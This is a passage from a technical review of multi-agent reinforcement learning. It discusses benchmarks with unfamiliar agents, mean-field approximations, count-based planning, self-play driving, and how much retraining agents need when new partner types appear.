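A large group may be easy to deal with if its members hardly affect one another. Geng and colleagues argue that difficulty depends on how many agents there are, how far they rely on each other, and how much their abilities differ. Experimenters have trained controllers for 2,510 traffic signals at once, but a signal is affected most directly by its neighbours. Hu and colleagues observe that interactions generally become sparser and more local as environments grow. We may therefore learn little from an experiment with a hundred agents about a game in which all hundred strongly affect each other.

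### How Melting Pot tests larger groups

Melting Pot is the main attempt to make testing with unfamiliar agents standard practice for larger groups. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with more than 80 test scenarios, and it has since grown to more than 250. Leibo and colleagues mention earlier work that used held-out opponents in capture the flag, Dota and StarCraft II, including AlphaStar, but that work did not provide a general benchmark.

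A standard scenario combines a game (the "substrate") with a "background population" of agents. The agents under test (the "focal population") can train in the game for as long as the researcher likes, but they never meet the background agents before the test and can't update their policies during it. The designers mostly used reinforcement learning to create the background agents, which takes less human work than writing each one by hand.

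The score is the average return of the focal agents alone. With m focal agents, it is

(1/m) · Σ R_i

where the sum covers only focal agents. The background agents' returns don't count, although Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring them separately to see whether the focal agents do well at others' expense.

In "resident" scenarios, focal agents are the majority, for example six out of eight, and the test is whether the group can keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join. In "visitor" scenarios, focal agents are the minority and often have to recognise and follow the conventions of the background population. In a third kind, every player is a copy of one focal policy, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

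When the focal population contains several policies, Melting Pot draws one independently for each focal seat, which penalises teams with a fixed division of labour. Suppose a football team learns one goalkeeper policy and ten outfield policies. If 11 independent draws fill the seats, the team has exactly one goalkeeper only 39% of the time and none 35% of the time. To do well, agents have to work out during play which role is needed. This is reasonable to require in ad hoc teamwork but harsh for a team that will always play together.

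Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own. Specialisation could be one reason. Wong and colleagues describe an experiment in which identical altruistic agents earned high rewards but became highly specialised, with some apparently leaving the work to others. Agents this specialised would struggle if tested without the teammates they relied on.

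Melting Pot doesn't isolate the effect of N or K, because its scenarios differ in game and background agents as well as in size. Comparing resident and visitor scenarios in the same game comes closer, since N stays fixed while the share of unfamiliar agents changes, but the background agents may still behave differently in the two scenarios.

Some researchers use Melting Pot without running its tests with unfamiliar agents. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and evaluated agents in four of its games but left out the test scenarios, because the researchers were interested in cooperation between agents that had trained together. Cross and colleagues did use the scenarios to test Hypothetical Minds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied a similar design to language-model agents. Entrants developed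 their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on held-out ones.

Twenty-three teams entered the Melting Pot contest. In the final phase, each team could submit up to three entries, which the organisers tested on 51 held-out scenarios. The winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular games, which was possible because entrants knew the games in advance, though they didn't know the other agents.

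Tešić and colleagues estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its pattern of successes and failures, using labels for the abilities each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required none of the labelled abilities, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at cooperating. The researchers suggest that some teams may have concentrated on scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit. They also say the labels need improvement, so the estimates of individual abilities are less certain than the scores.

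The contest shows that unfamiliar agents alone don't make a good test of agent modelling. If one fixed policy earns a high score with every background population, an entrant gains little by working out who the other agents are. A better test would include only scenarios where the best response changes with the line-up. The designers could check this by training a separate best response for each background population and testing it with the others, as the developers of GPL did with single teammates. With larger groups, they would again have to choose which of the many line-ups to check.

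## Replacing individual models with groups and averages

Melting Pot's games have at most 16 players. Other methods handle hundreds or thousands of agents, but they don't predict each one individually. The ego agent predicts only what the group does on average, or how many agents take each action.

### One average for all the neighbours

The best-known version comes from Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the value of a joint action is an average over pairs. If the ego agent takes action a in state s, and its n neighbours take actions b₁, …, b_n, the value is

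Q(s, a, b₁, …, b_n) = (1/n) · Σ_k Q(s, a, b_k)

GPL also splits values into pairwise terms, but it keeps an embedding of each teammate, so the same action can have a different value depending on who takes it. Here, one function covers every neighbour, and its input doesn't include the neighbour's identity.

The next step writes each action as a list of zeros with a single 1. With two actions, left is (1, 0) and right is (0, 1). The neighbours' average action b̄ is then the share of them taking each action. If three out of four turn left, b̄ = (0.75, 0.25). Each b_k equals b̄ plus a deviation δ_k, and a Taylor expansion around b̄ gives

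(1/n) · Σ_k Q(s, a, b_k) = Q(s, a, b̄) + ∇Q · (1/n) Σ_k δ_k + (1/2n) · Σ_k δ_k · H_k δ_k

where ∇Q is the gradient with respect to the neighbour's action and H_k holds the second derivatives. The middle term is zero because the deviations add up to zero. Yang and colleagues drop the last term. They argue that it is small if Q is smooth, and that the neighbours' contributions to it tend to cancel if the neighbours are similar. This leaves Q(s, a, b̄), in which a single imaginary neighbour takes the average action. With 99 neighbours and six actions, the ego agent works with six proportions instead of about 10⁷⁷ joint actions.

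With a finite set of actions, dropping the last term need not cause any error. The pairwise value has one number for each action a neighbour might take, so its average over the neighbours depends only on how many take each action, which b̄ records. The loss of accuracy comes from the first equation, which assumes that neighbours are interchangeable and that no combination of them has an effect beyond their individual effects. Later work often states interchangeability as a condition. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, assumes throughout that agents are "homogeneous and indistinguishable".

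Yang and colleagues tested two mean-field algorithms against four alternatives with 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 9, and the group's reward is highest when the total is about 445. All six methods did well with 100 agents, but only the mean-field methods still learned with 500 or 1,000.

This game suits averages unusually well, because only the total matters, and the average action determines it exactly. The larger groups also had a harder task. If 100 agents choose at random, their total is about 450, which is almost perfect. With 1,000 agents, the random total is about 4,500, so most of them have to learn to choose 0. The task was equally hard for every method, so the mean-field methods' advantage is real, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of N.

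In a battle between two armies of 64 identical soldiers, mean-field Q-learning beat ordinary Q-learning, in which each agent ignores what the others do. But ordinary Q-learning did better than a second mean-field algorithm that used a different learning rule, so averaging alone does not explain the results. The ranking was the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256.

### When the average misleads

Suppose ten robots approach the ego agent one at a time, and each turns left or right. The ego agent guesses which way each will turn, gaining 1 point for a correct guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. In one population, five robots always turn left and five always turn right. In the other, every robot chooses at random.

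| | Five always left, five always right | All choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Expected average action | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Points per guess, using the average | 0 | 0 |
| Points per guess, knowing each robot's habit | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that exactly five turn left | 100% | 25% |

The average is the same in both populations. In the first, an ego agent that relies on it scores a full point less per guess than it could with a better model. In the second, the agent loses nothing by using the average, because no model could do better. Even if only the totals matter, the average can be inadequate, as the last row shows. If each side has room for five robots, the first population always fits, but the second overflows three times out of four.

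Giving important neighbours more weight keeps a distant crowd from obscuring one nearby opponent in the average. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) trains a network to decide which neighbours matter most to an agent and to leave out unimportant ones. But if a neighbour turning left and one turning right get equal weight, the average of their actions is still (0.5, 0.5).

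### One average per type

*Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single average with one for each type. The value becomes Q(s, a, b̄₁, …, b̄_K), where b̄_k is the average action of type-k neighbours. In the example, the averages are (1, 0) for the left-turners and (0, 1) for the right-turners, so the ego agent can guess correctly if it knows the type of each robot it meets.

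The paper's example has an agent with four neighbours. It earns 2 points for spinning in the same direction as the first two neighbours and loses 2 for matching the other two. The first pair spins up and the second down for two rounds, and they swap in the third. With a single average, all three rounds look alike, since two neighbours spin up and two spin down. After learning from all three, the agent values spinning up at 0.142 and spinning down at −0.142, although down is correct in the third round. With one average per pair, it treats the third round as a new situation and values down at 0.2 and up at −0.2.

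They also prove that the error in the value is at most Lε/2, where L measures how sharply the value function bends and ε is the average distance between an agent's action and the average action for its type. Among the ten robots, a single average gives ε ≈ 0.71 in both populations. Using two averages reduces ε to zero for the robots with fixed habits but leaves it large for those that choose at random. A large ε therefore doesn't always mean the ego agent is missing something it could have known.

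The experiments used three games with hundreds of agents. In each, the multi-type method competed against ordinary Q-learning and the two single-average methods of Yang and colleagues.

| Game | Agents | How the learner knew the types | Result for the multi-type method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle | Four teams of 72 | One type per team | Won 60% of 1,000 games |
| Battle with food to collect | Four teams | One type per team | Won most often; training settled after about 1,500 episodes, against 1,800 for the others |
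| Predator-prey | Two groups of 45 predators and two of 90 prey | Grouped agents by their recent actions | Won most often, but less often than in the other games; training settled after about 1,300 episodes, against 1,700 |

If no games were tied, every other team won at most 40% of the team battles, so the margin over either single-average method was at least 20 percentage points. Some of that margin may come from how the teams were matched. Each team received extra reward for attacking one particular rival, and the multi-type team's preferred target used the algorithm that had learned worst in training. The algorithms did not swap teams in these battles. In predator-prey, they swapped every 200 games, so the smaller advantage there is better evidence for separate averages.

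The predator-prey result also shows that the learner can find the types itself, much as TALENTS clusters partners by their behaviour. The types were easy to tell apart, because predators mostly attack and prey mostly move. In the first 600 training episodes, before the agents' strategies had diverged, separate averages gave no advantage and sometimes did worse.

With one type per agent, the method recovers the exact value function, but the network still has to learn that function. With 288 types, it would have to learn how to respond to 288 separate averages, each describing one agent, and would meet most combinations of them rarely or never. Using more types therefore carries a risk of overfitting, although Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues argue, because the recovered function is exact, that it only requires more computation.

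### How the error depends on the size of each type

In *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) bound the error from approximating a cooperative population of K types, with N_k agents of type k, by an infinite population in which each type's behaviour is exactly its average. The error is the difference between the two populations' average returns, and the bound depends on how the types affect one another.

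If each type affects the others in proportion to its share of the population, the error is at most of order

(1/N) · Σ_k √N_k

which equals √(K/N) when all types are the same size. If what matters is how each type behaves on average, however few members it has, the bound becomes

Σ_k 1/√N_k

Both bounds are multiplied by √X + √U, where X is the number of states an agent can be in and U is the number of actions. The table leaves out this factor and the other constants, so its figures show how the bounds grow but do not predict losses.

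| 1,000 agents | Influence by share of population | Influence by type, whatever its size |
|---|---|---|
| One type | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Two types of 500 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| One type of 999 and a single different agent | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| Ten types of 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 types of ten | 0.32 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 types of one | 1.00 | 1,000 |

The third row shows that whether an average is safe depends on more than the number of agents. A single unusual driver among 1,000 hardly changes the first bound. But if the unusual agent controls the traffic lights, the second bound applies, and its guarantee is useless because there is only one such agent to average over.

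These are upper bounds, so the actual error may be much smaller. They hold only if agents discount future rewards heavily enough that the discount factor γ is below 1/S, where S starts at 1 and rises with how strongly agents and their surroundings respond to the population. If S is 1.25, γ must be below 0.8, so a reward ten steps away counts for at most about a tenth of its value. Mondal and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor for very heterogeneous populations.

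### Planning by counts

A planner can count how many agents take each action instead of using averages. When firefighters tackle a blaze, for example, the outcome may depend on how many there are, but not on which ones. Joint actions with the same counts then have the same consequences, so the planner can treat them as one. Sonu and colleagues' planner relies on this property, which is called anonymity.

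If there are m actions and N_k agents of type k, the number of possible sets of counts is the product over types of C(N_k + m − 1, m − 1). For a fixed number of types, this is a polynomial in N, the total number of agents. It grows quickly with the number of types, as in the example of 50 agents with four actions each.

| Types | Sets of counts |
|---|---|
| One type of 50 | 23,426 |
| Two types of 25 | 10.7 million |
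| Five types of ten | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| Ten types of five | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 50 types of one | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

In the last row, every agent is of a different type, so counting doesn't reduce the number of cases. There are 4⁵⁰ sets of counts, the same as the number of joint actions.

*Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2019) applied counts to teams whose members come and go. In its simulations, 40 to 50 firefighters tackle wildfires without communicating. Small fires need at least ten agents working together, and huge ones need at least 30. Agents that run out of fire suppressant leave to recharge for two steps on average, so each agent must predict who is present as well as what they will do. No team had more than two types, ground crews and helicopters, and the planner was given each agent's type. The largest problems had up to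 1.27 × 10³⁰ joint actions but at most 9.7 million sets of counts.

Their planner saves more computation by modelling only a random sample of each type of agent, as in an opinion poll. It predicts what the sampled agents will do and assumes that the rest of that type will act in the same proportions. To estimate the share of 50 similar agents taking an action to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, it must model 34 of them. To estimate it to within 0.2, it must model only 18.

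Sampling works best when each type has many agents. By the same formula, 1,000 agents of one type require a sample of about 90. If they are divided into ten types of 100, the planner has to model 51 of each, or 510 in all. With 100 types of ten, it has to model all 1,000.

The planner earned significantly more reward than two simpler methods in four of the five simulations and matched the better of them in the other. An earlier planner for open teams had produced no usable policy after almost a week on the simplest problem, even with only ten agents.

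In the four harder simulations, modelling fewer agents improved the results. Each decision had a time limit of 5 or 20 seconds, and a planner that spent less time modelling agents could simulate more possible futures. In one simulation, sampling error also helped by making agents favour one of two equally good fires instead of hesitating between them. The comparison covers planning under a time limit, and a planner without one might benefit from modelling every agent. The teams were only partly open, since agents left and returned but no new ones joined.

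### Learning to drive among varied drivers

A designer can also give up agent models and train a policy among many varied agents. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated traffic. Its simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users in each world, all controlled by copies of one network. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres of driving and took under ten days on a machine with eight GPUs.

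The copies behave differently because each has its own preferences. Every agent's reward combines terms for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The simulator draws the weights on these terms at random for each agent, so some drivers are cautious, others often run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. The simulator also varies the type of agent, from pedestrian to heavy truck. An agent knows its own weights but not anyone else's, and sees only other agents' sizes, positions, directions and speeds.

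The researchers then tested the policy without further training on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best earlier system on each, although each of those had been built for that benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In further self-play, it drove about three million kilometres between incidents.

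Gigaflow's training traffic had some variety, but *SHRED* (2026) points out that all its road users share one model of movement and one way of choosing destinations, and differ only in the settings given to the network. The test traffic was also simpler than real traffic. CARLA's vehicles follow written rules, and those in nuPlan and Waymax follow variants of a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. Waymax's vehicles do so along paths that human drivers took, but those drivers could not react to the policy.

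### Do drivers need models of each other?

Gigaflow is strong evidence that an agent can do well among many others without explicit models of them. Its network has no memory, so it can't build up evidence about a particular driver, as a Bayesian agent or a recurrent network could. It processes each neighbour with the same small network and keeps the largest value of each feature across neighbours instead of the average, so one dangerous car can affect the decision as much in heavy traffic as on an empty road.

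But traffic is an unusually easy case, because much of what matters about other drivers is visible in their positions and speeds. If a car approaches a junction too fast, the ego agent should brake whether the driver is reckless or distracted, so it doesn't need to tell the two apart.

Coordinating with strangers is also easier on roads because many of the conventions are already fixed. Unlike the two people in the corridor, drivers can tell which side to use from the lane directions on the map. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy on both ordinary and mirrored maps, and it handled left-hand and right-hand traffic in nuPlan. It could read this convention from the map without inferring it from other drivers.

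A smaller project supports this explanation. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 agents at a time and networks about a tenth of the size. On CARLA's standard test routes, their two policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The second policy still collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow, and lost points mainly by breaking rules and leaving its route.

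The policy had received no penalty for ignoring stop signs, and it usually stopped at them only when another vehicle was coming. In 62% of the stop-sign violations that the researchers reviewed, it had no vehicle to give way to. Self-play had taught it to avoid others but not to follow a rule that applies even when nobody else is there. It also got stuck when it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming the other way. Both braked and neither then moved to clear the road, a coordination problem that the map doesn't solve.

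Human drivers also follow conventions that maps don't record. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can drift from human behaviour and become unable to coordinate safely with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measured how much a few human demonstrations help. The table gives results in traffic that follows the standard distance-keeping formula.

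| Maps used in self-play | Human demonstrations | Score (0 to 1) | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.296 | 46.6% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 0.432 | 36.6% |
| 100 | None | 0.577 | 34.6% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 0.661 | 22.4% |
| 50,000 | None | 0.893 | 7.6% |

When there were few maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving helped considerably, and adding three hours helped less. Self-play on 50,000 maps with no human data did far better than either of the small training sets with demonstrations. This suggests that much of the weaker policies' shortfall came from too little experience of different roads, though formula-driven traffic is a poor test of whether a policy has learned human driving habits.

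Driving seems to work without individual models because the road, the rules and the visible motion of other vehicles supply most of the information such models would. The same approach may not work in the signalling game with 24 private codes, where a partner's past behaviour is the only clue to the right response. A more direct test of whether individual models would help in driving would be to give the policy every driver's preference weights. If it then drove better, an agent model would have something useful to infer, but if it didn't, knowing other drivers' types would be of little use in traffic.

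### Many agents who are all different

Averages, counts and samples simplify modelling only when many agents fall into a few types. They don't simplify it for a rescue team of 20 specialists who each have different skills and habits. Each specialist is a separate type, so a type's average action is just that specialist's action, there are as many possible counts as joint actions, and a sample from every type includes the whole team. The ego agent also can't ignore unusual specialists if losing any one of them could ruin the mission.

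Recent work has done more to let types differ from one another than to increase their number. *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder than Single-Agent RL* (2024) defines mean-field games in which each type has its own states, actions and rewards. SHRED trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together and gives each type its own way of moving, rewards and method of choosing destinations. Both make the types more realistic, but SHRED still has only three broad types of road user, each with many members.

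A compromise is to model a few important agents individually and average the rest. In a group of 100, for example, the ego agent could model three others individually and use one average for the other 96. The attention weights described earlier could help choose the three. Eck and colleagues' sampling is already more likely to pick agents with many available actions, which they expect to be the most influential. The compromise works only when there are few important agents, because even ten agents with six actions each have about 60 million joint actions.

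## What must be retrained when new agents appear

Suppose a foraging robot has trained with nine types of teammate. After deployment it meets a tenth, which waits beside an item until another robot joins it. If one of the robot's policies already leads it to help waiting teammates, the robot can treat the newcomer as a familiar type and lose little performance. If no policy suits the newcomer, up to four parts of the system may need to change.

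| Part | Data | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of types | Enough behaviour to show that no listed type fits | The newcomer's actions | A period of observation |
| Predictor | Examples of its behaviour, labelled with whatever the predictor outputs | Its actions, and sometimes its goals or reasoning | Hours in a small foraging game |
| Response policy | Episodes played with the newcomer | The newcomer, a copy or an imitation | Up to millions of episodes in a card game |
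| Tests | Episodes with line-ups that include the newcomer, and repeats of old tests | The newcomer and the old types together | Rises steeply with the number of agents |

A policy that takes predictions as an input has adjusted to one predictor's outputs, including its errors, so a new predictor may make the policy worse until it trains again. Separate modules reduce how much must be retrained. In TBS, which chooses among specialists, a new partner that fits no existing cluster would require a new specialist and a new cluster predictor. The global predictor would also need retraining, because it learns from all partners, but the old specialists could stay as they are.

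The number of line-ups to test, ignoring order, depends on both the number of agents and the number of types. With a single partner, a tenth type adds one line-up to the existing nine. With four teammates, it adds 220 to the existing 495. With nine teammates, it adds 24,310, which doubles the total.

### Millions of games with a new partner

Some of the clearest measurements of how much retraining agents need come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Two strong agents from different training runs may score almost nothing together because they use different conventions for what hints mean.

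In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) paired five trained agents with unfamiliar partners and let the agents continue learning while the partners' policies stayed fixed. All five agents used the same update rule at this stage, so the experiment mainly compares their starting points. One had trained with independent Q-learning (IQL), a simple method that treats the partner as part of the environment. Another had trained with off-belief learning (OBL), a leading method for zero-shot coordination. OBL trains an agent as if all earlier moves had come from a fixed random policy, which discourages it from reading private meanings into them.

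The learners needed millions of episodes to adapt to partners trained by a different method. Even with careful tuning, none adapted well to a group of partners in fewer than thousands of episodes. With the most varied partners, the IQL and OBL agents started from the same score. IQL was ahead after 20,000 episodes, but OBL was ahead after 200,000. OBL also reached the highest final score with a less varied set of partners, although that set included another OBL agent. Preparing an agent for unfamiliar partners therefore didn't make it learn from them faster, but it did give OBL a better final policy.

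To combine speed and final performance, the researchers defined adaptation regret. Over T episodes it is

R_T = T · C* − E[C₁ + … + C_T]

where C_t is the score in episode t and C* is the best possible score, here 25. This measure can favour an agent that never adapts. Suppose one agent improves steadily from 5 points to 20 while another stays at 15. The improving agent loses 12.5 points per episode on average and the other only 10, so the agent that learned nothing has less regret. Nekoei and colleagues noticed the same problem and also reported the scores at several points during adaptation.

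### Keeping the old partners

An agent that retrains with a newcomer may forget how to play with its earlier partners. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (*Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, 2021) trained a Hanabi agent with five partners in turn, drawn from a pool of more than 100. They then measured its average score with all five, and how far its score with earlier partners had fallen from its best. The table converts their results to Hanabi's 25-point scale.

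| Training method | Average score | Average drop with earlier partners |
|---|---|---|
| One partner after another, no safeguard | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Limits on changing weights that mattered for earlier partners | 13.8 | 7.0 |
| Stored games with earlier partners mixed in, slower learning | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| All five partners together | 17.5 | 0 |

The version with stored games forgot little but learned less from each new partner. Training with all five partners together worked best. It requires the designer to keep a working copy of every earlier partner, which may be impossible if those partners belong to someone else.

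The agent regained some of the lost skill quickly. When it could train with a partner before the test, 50 updates helped considerably more than 10, and further updates added little. This is consistent with the millions of episodes in the later study, because here the agent had already trained with the partners.

Retraining can also prepare an agent for partners it hasn't met. One IQL agent averaged 8.2 points with a varied set of 20 unfamiliar agents. After it trained with the five partners while also replaying stored games, it averaged 16.3 with the same set, but its score with itself fell from 23.9 to 20.9. Both Hanabi studies used two players and fixed partners. Preliminary experiments in the earlier study suggested that partners that also learn would be extremely difficult for current methods to handle.

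### A predictor that the policy ignores

In preliminary runs of their foraging game, Petran and Edelkamp found that the network producing the heatmap of the opponent's likely destination had to train before the policy did. If both networks started from scratch together, the early heatmaps were noise, and the policy learned to ignore them and kept ignoring them even after they improved. Adding a predictor to a system may therefore require training in stages.

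The predictor first learned from games between two kinds of simple forager. One goes to the nearest food but gives way if it estimates that the learner is closer. The other picks a food item at random and pursues it until it is gone. The program labelled these games using the full game state, including positions hidden from the learner. The policy then trained against only the nearest-food forager, while the predictor continued to learn. Training one plain learner and one learner with heatmaps took about seven hours on a single GPU.

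The researchers tested the policy without further training against both foragers and a tracker, which sees the whole map. The tracker races to the food nearest the learner and waits there to keep the learner from getting it. The table shows how many more items per episode the learner with heatmaps collected than the plain learner, on the map with scattered food and in settings where both learners trained reliably. "Blanked" means the researchers set every heatmap value to zero during the test.

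| Opponent | Short view | Short view, blanked | Longer view | Longer view, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-food forager | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random-food forager | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The advantage carried over to the random-food forager, and most of it depended on having the heatmap during play. This opponent was new to the policy, but the predictor had already trained on its games, so the result doesn't show that a predictor works on an unfamiliar type of opponent. The +0.31 is also no larger than the variation between training runs.

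The advantage nearly vanished against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp argue that a forager's destination is new information to the learner, while a tracker's target depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. However, the tracker was also the only opponent missing from the predictor's training games, so poor predictions could have had the same effect. Training the predictor on the tracker's games as well would help separate the two explanations.

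The researchers acknowledge that the policy may do badly in the blanking test because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing, since it never saw an all-zero heatmap in training. Replacing the heatmap with one from a different episode would keep the input realistic while removing its connection to the current opponent.

### Adapting with fixed weights

An agent whose network takes recent play as input can also adapt without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined it with planning in a method called OMIS. They first trained a best response to each of ten opponent policies. They then trained a transformer on games between each best response and its opponent to choose the agent's own actions, predict the opponents' actions and estimate future rewards.

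During play, OMIS simulates several short continuations of the game for each possible action. The transformer supplies both sides' moves and estimates the value of the final position. OMIS takes the action with the best average result if its estimated value passes a threshold. Otherwise, it follows the transformer's first choice. This replaces retraining with extra computation at every step. With six actions, ten continuations per action and five steps per continuation, one decision would take 300 simulated steps.

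The OMIS experiments used three opponents in predator-prey and one each in foraging and Overcooked. The opponents switched policies every 20 episodes. OMIS generally earned more reward than the alternatives, whether the test opponents were familiar, unfamiliar or a mixture. But the unfamiliar opponents were probably not a new kind of agent, because they came from the same population as the training opponents, all produced by a single algorithm that rewards variety.

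Even so, predictions were less accurate with unfamiliar opponents than with familiar ones. Accuracy fell from 60% to 46% in predator-prey, from 63% to 56% in foraging, and from 80% to 64% in Overcooked. The researchers describe the drop as not significant, but in Overcooked the share of wrong predictions rose by about three quarters. OMIS still performed well, which suggests that it doesn't need very accurate predictions in these games.

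The theoretical guarantees for OMIS are weaker for new opponent types than for old ones. Jing and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the transformer treats an unfamiliar opponent as the training opponent with the closest action probabilities. They also prove that planning improves the policy against the opponent that the transformer has identified. If the real opponent is of a new type, this improvement is guaranteed only against the closest training opponent.

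OMIS also assumes that the ego agent sees the full state of the game and everyone's past actions, and that it knows the rules well enough to simulate the game. With a learned model in place of the true rules, OMIS lost some of its advantage but still did better than the transformer alone.

### When new partners come from a different source

The two in-context methods adapted far less in Jing and colleagues' 2026 OvercookedV2 benchmark, where the test partners were hand-written. The training data covered 80 partners and about 150 million steps of play. In familiar kitchens, the methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points with the new partners, while an ego agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. Longer histories, larger networks and access to the partner's actions made little consistent difference.

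The methods in the benchmark failed to adapt to held-out partners that had learned by reinforcement learning, as the training partners had, as well as to new kinds of partner. In-context learning can therefore fail even for new individuals of a familiar kind. OMIS had other advantages, including a view of the whole game and a simulator for planning.

Some of the kitchens were also poor tests of adaptation. In four of the six, the most capable partners earned 35 to 40 points with a random ego agent and 40 with a trained one, so training could add little. In another kitchen, the trained agents did worse than the random agent when paired with the least capable partners, scoring −18.0 and −23.4 compared with 0.

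Designers can try to make unfamiliar opponents rarer after deployment by continually adding new ones during training. In *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) generate opponents with different strengths and styles and use them to train whichever modelling method the designer has chosen. They report that every modelling method they tried generalised better with these opponents than with a fixed set. This approach moves much of the training work to before deployment, and it helps only if the generated opponents are similar enough to the agents that later appear.

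In-context methods also need a context long enough to hold evidence about the other agents. *StratFormer*, a 2026 method for games with hidden information, adapts through a transformer's attention to past behaviour, without updating weights during play. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) takes a similar approach and acknowledges that history length largely determines how well it can model opponents. A longer history allows it to model more opponents but requires a larger network and more training. A system that needs 2,000 tokens of history per agent would need about 200,000 for 99 other agents.

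### Training on a partner's reasoning

Language-model agents offer another source of training data, because they often write out their reasoning before acting. *ToM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to anticipate a partner's thoughts. During training, a copy of the model plays the partner and writes its reasoning, and a program takes ten of the network's internal vectors from different points in that text. The ego agent, which can't see the text, learns to produce ten vectors that point in the same directions. During play, it generates ten such vectors and uses them as additional input when it reasons and acts.

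Training requires the partner's reasoning text. It also requires both agents to use the same base model, because the method compares their internal vectors directly. Play requires neither, so the researchers could test the trained agent in Overcooked with partners from other model families. The scores in the table are averages over three kitchens.

| Partner | Untrained agent | ToM2VEC agent | Gain |
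|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 106.3 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 167.3 | 184.7 | 10% |
| Gemma-4 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 10% |

The agent kept its advantage with both unfamiliar partners. But it gained almost the same percentage with all three partners, which we would also expect if training had only made it better at cooking. Other tests suggest it did learn something about partners. It predicted a partner's next action correctly 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the untrained model, and it was better at judging what the partner believed about it. A more direct test would replace the vectors with ones from an episode with a different partner and check whether the team's score falls.

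Sivakumaran and colleagues used five sets of tasks, including negotiation and Hanabi, but tested transfer to other model families only in two-player Overcooked. They also collected separate training data for each set of tasks, including 4,000 game states for Overcooked. ToM2VEC may therefore avoid retraining for a new partner in a familiar game, but the experiments don't show this for a new game. Training used up to 84 GB of memory. During play, the vectors added about 1.2 seconds to responses that already took 11.5 seconds.

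### Whether large pre-trained models remove the problem

A large language model might need only a description of the newcomer instead of new training. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) applies this idea to repeated negotiations. An unmodified language model reads the record of earlier rounds and simulates the opponent, so the ego agent can try out possible moves. A new opponent requires a new record, but the model's weights stay the same. According to the paper, repeated fine-tuning would need too much data and be too slow during live play.

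The failures in OvercookedV2 are weak evidence against this approach, since those transformers were trained only on games in one kind of kitchen. The ToM2VEC results are more relevant but mixed. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason about its partner raised its average score by 1.7 points, while training raised it by 12.0. Telling it the partner's next action and intention raised it by 23.0, so asking it to reason captured little of the available benefit. However, Qwen3-8B is a small model. Replacing its partner with GPT-5.4 raised the team's score by about 72 points, far more than any of the training did, so in this game a generally more capable partner helped more than a better model of the partner.

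Pre-trained models therefore make it plausible that designers will often be able to leave the weights unchanged. The models still need evidence about arbitrary conventions. In the signalling game with 24 private codes, even a perfect reasoner has to see the partner's code in use. Designers also still need to run tests, because a model that adapts to a newcomer by reading its history may respond badly, and the number of line-ups to check is the same whether or not any weights have changed.

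### From games to deployed systems

All these measurements come from games, so they give only indirect evidence of how much retraining a deployed vehicle, warehouse robot, trading program or software agent needs when it meets a new type of agent. The self-play driving policies coped with unfamiliar traffic without retraining, but those tests also took place in simulators.

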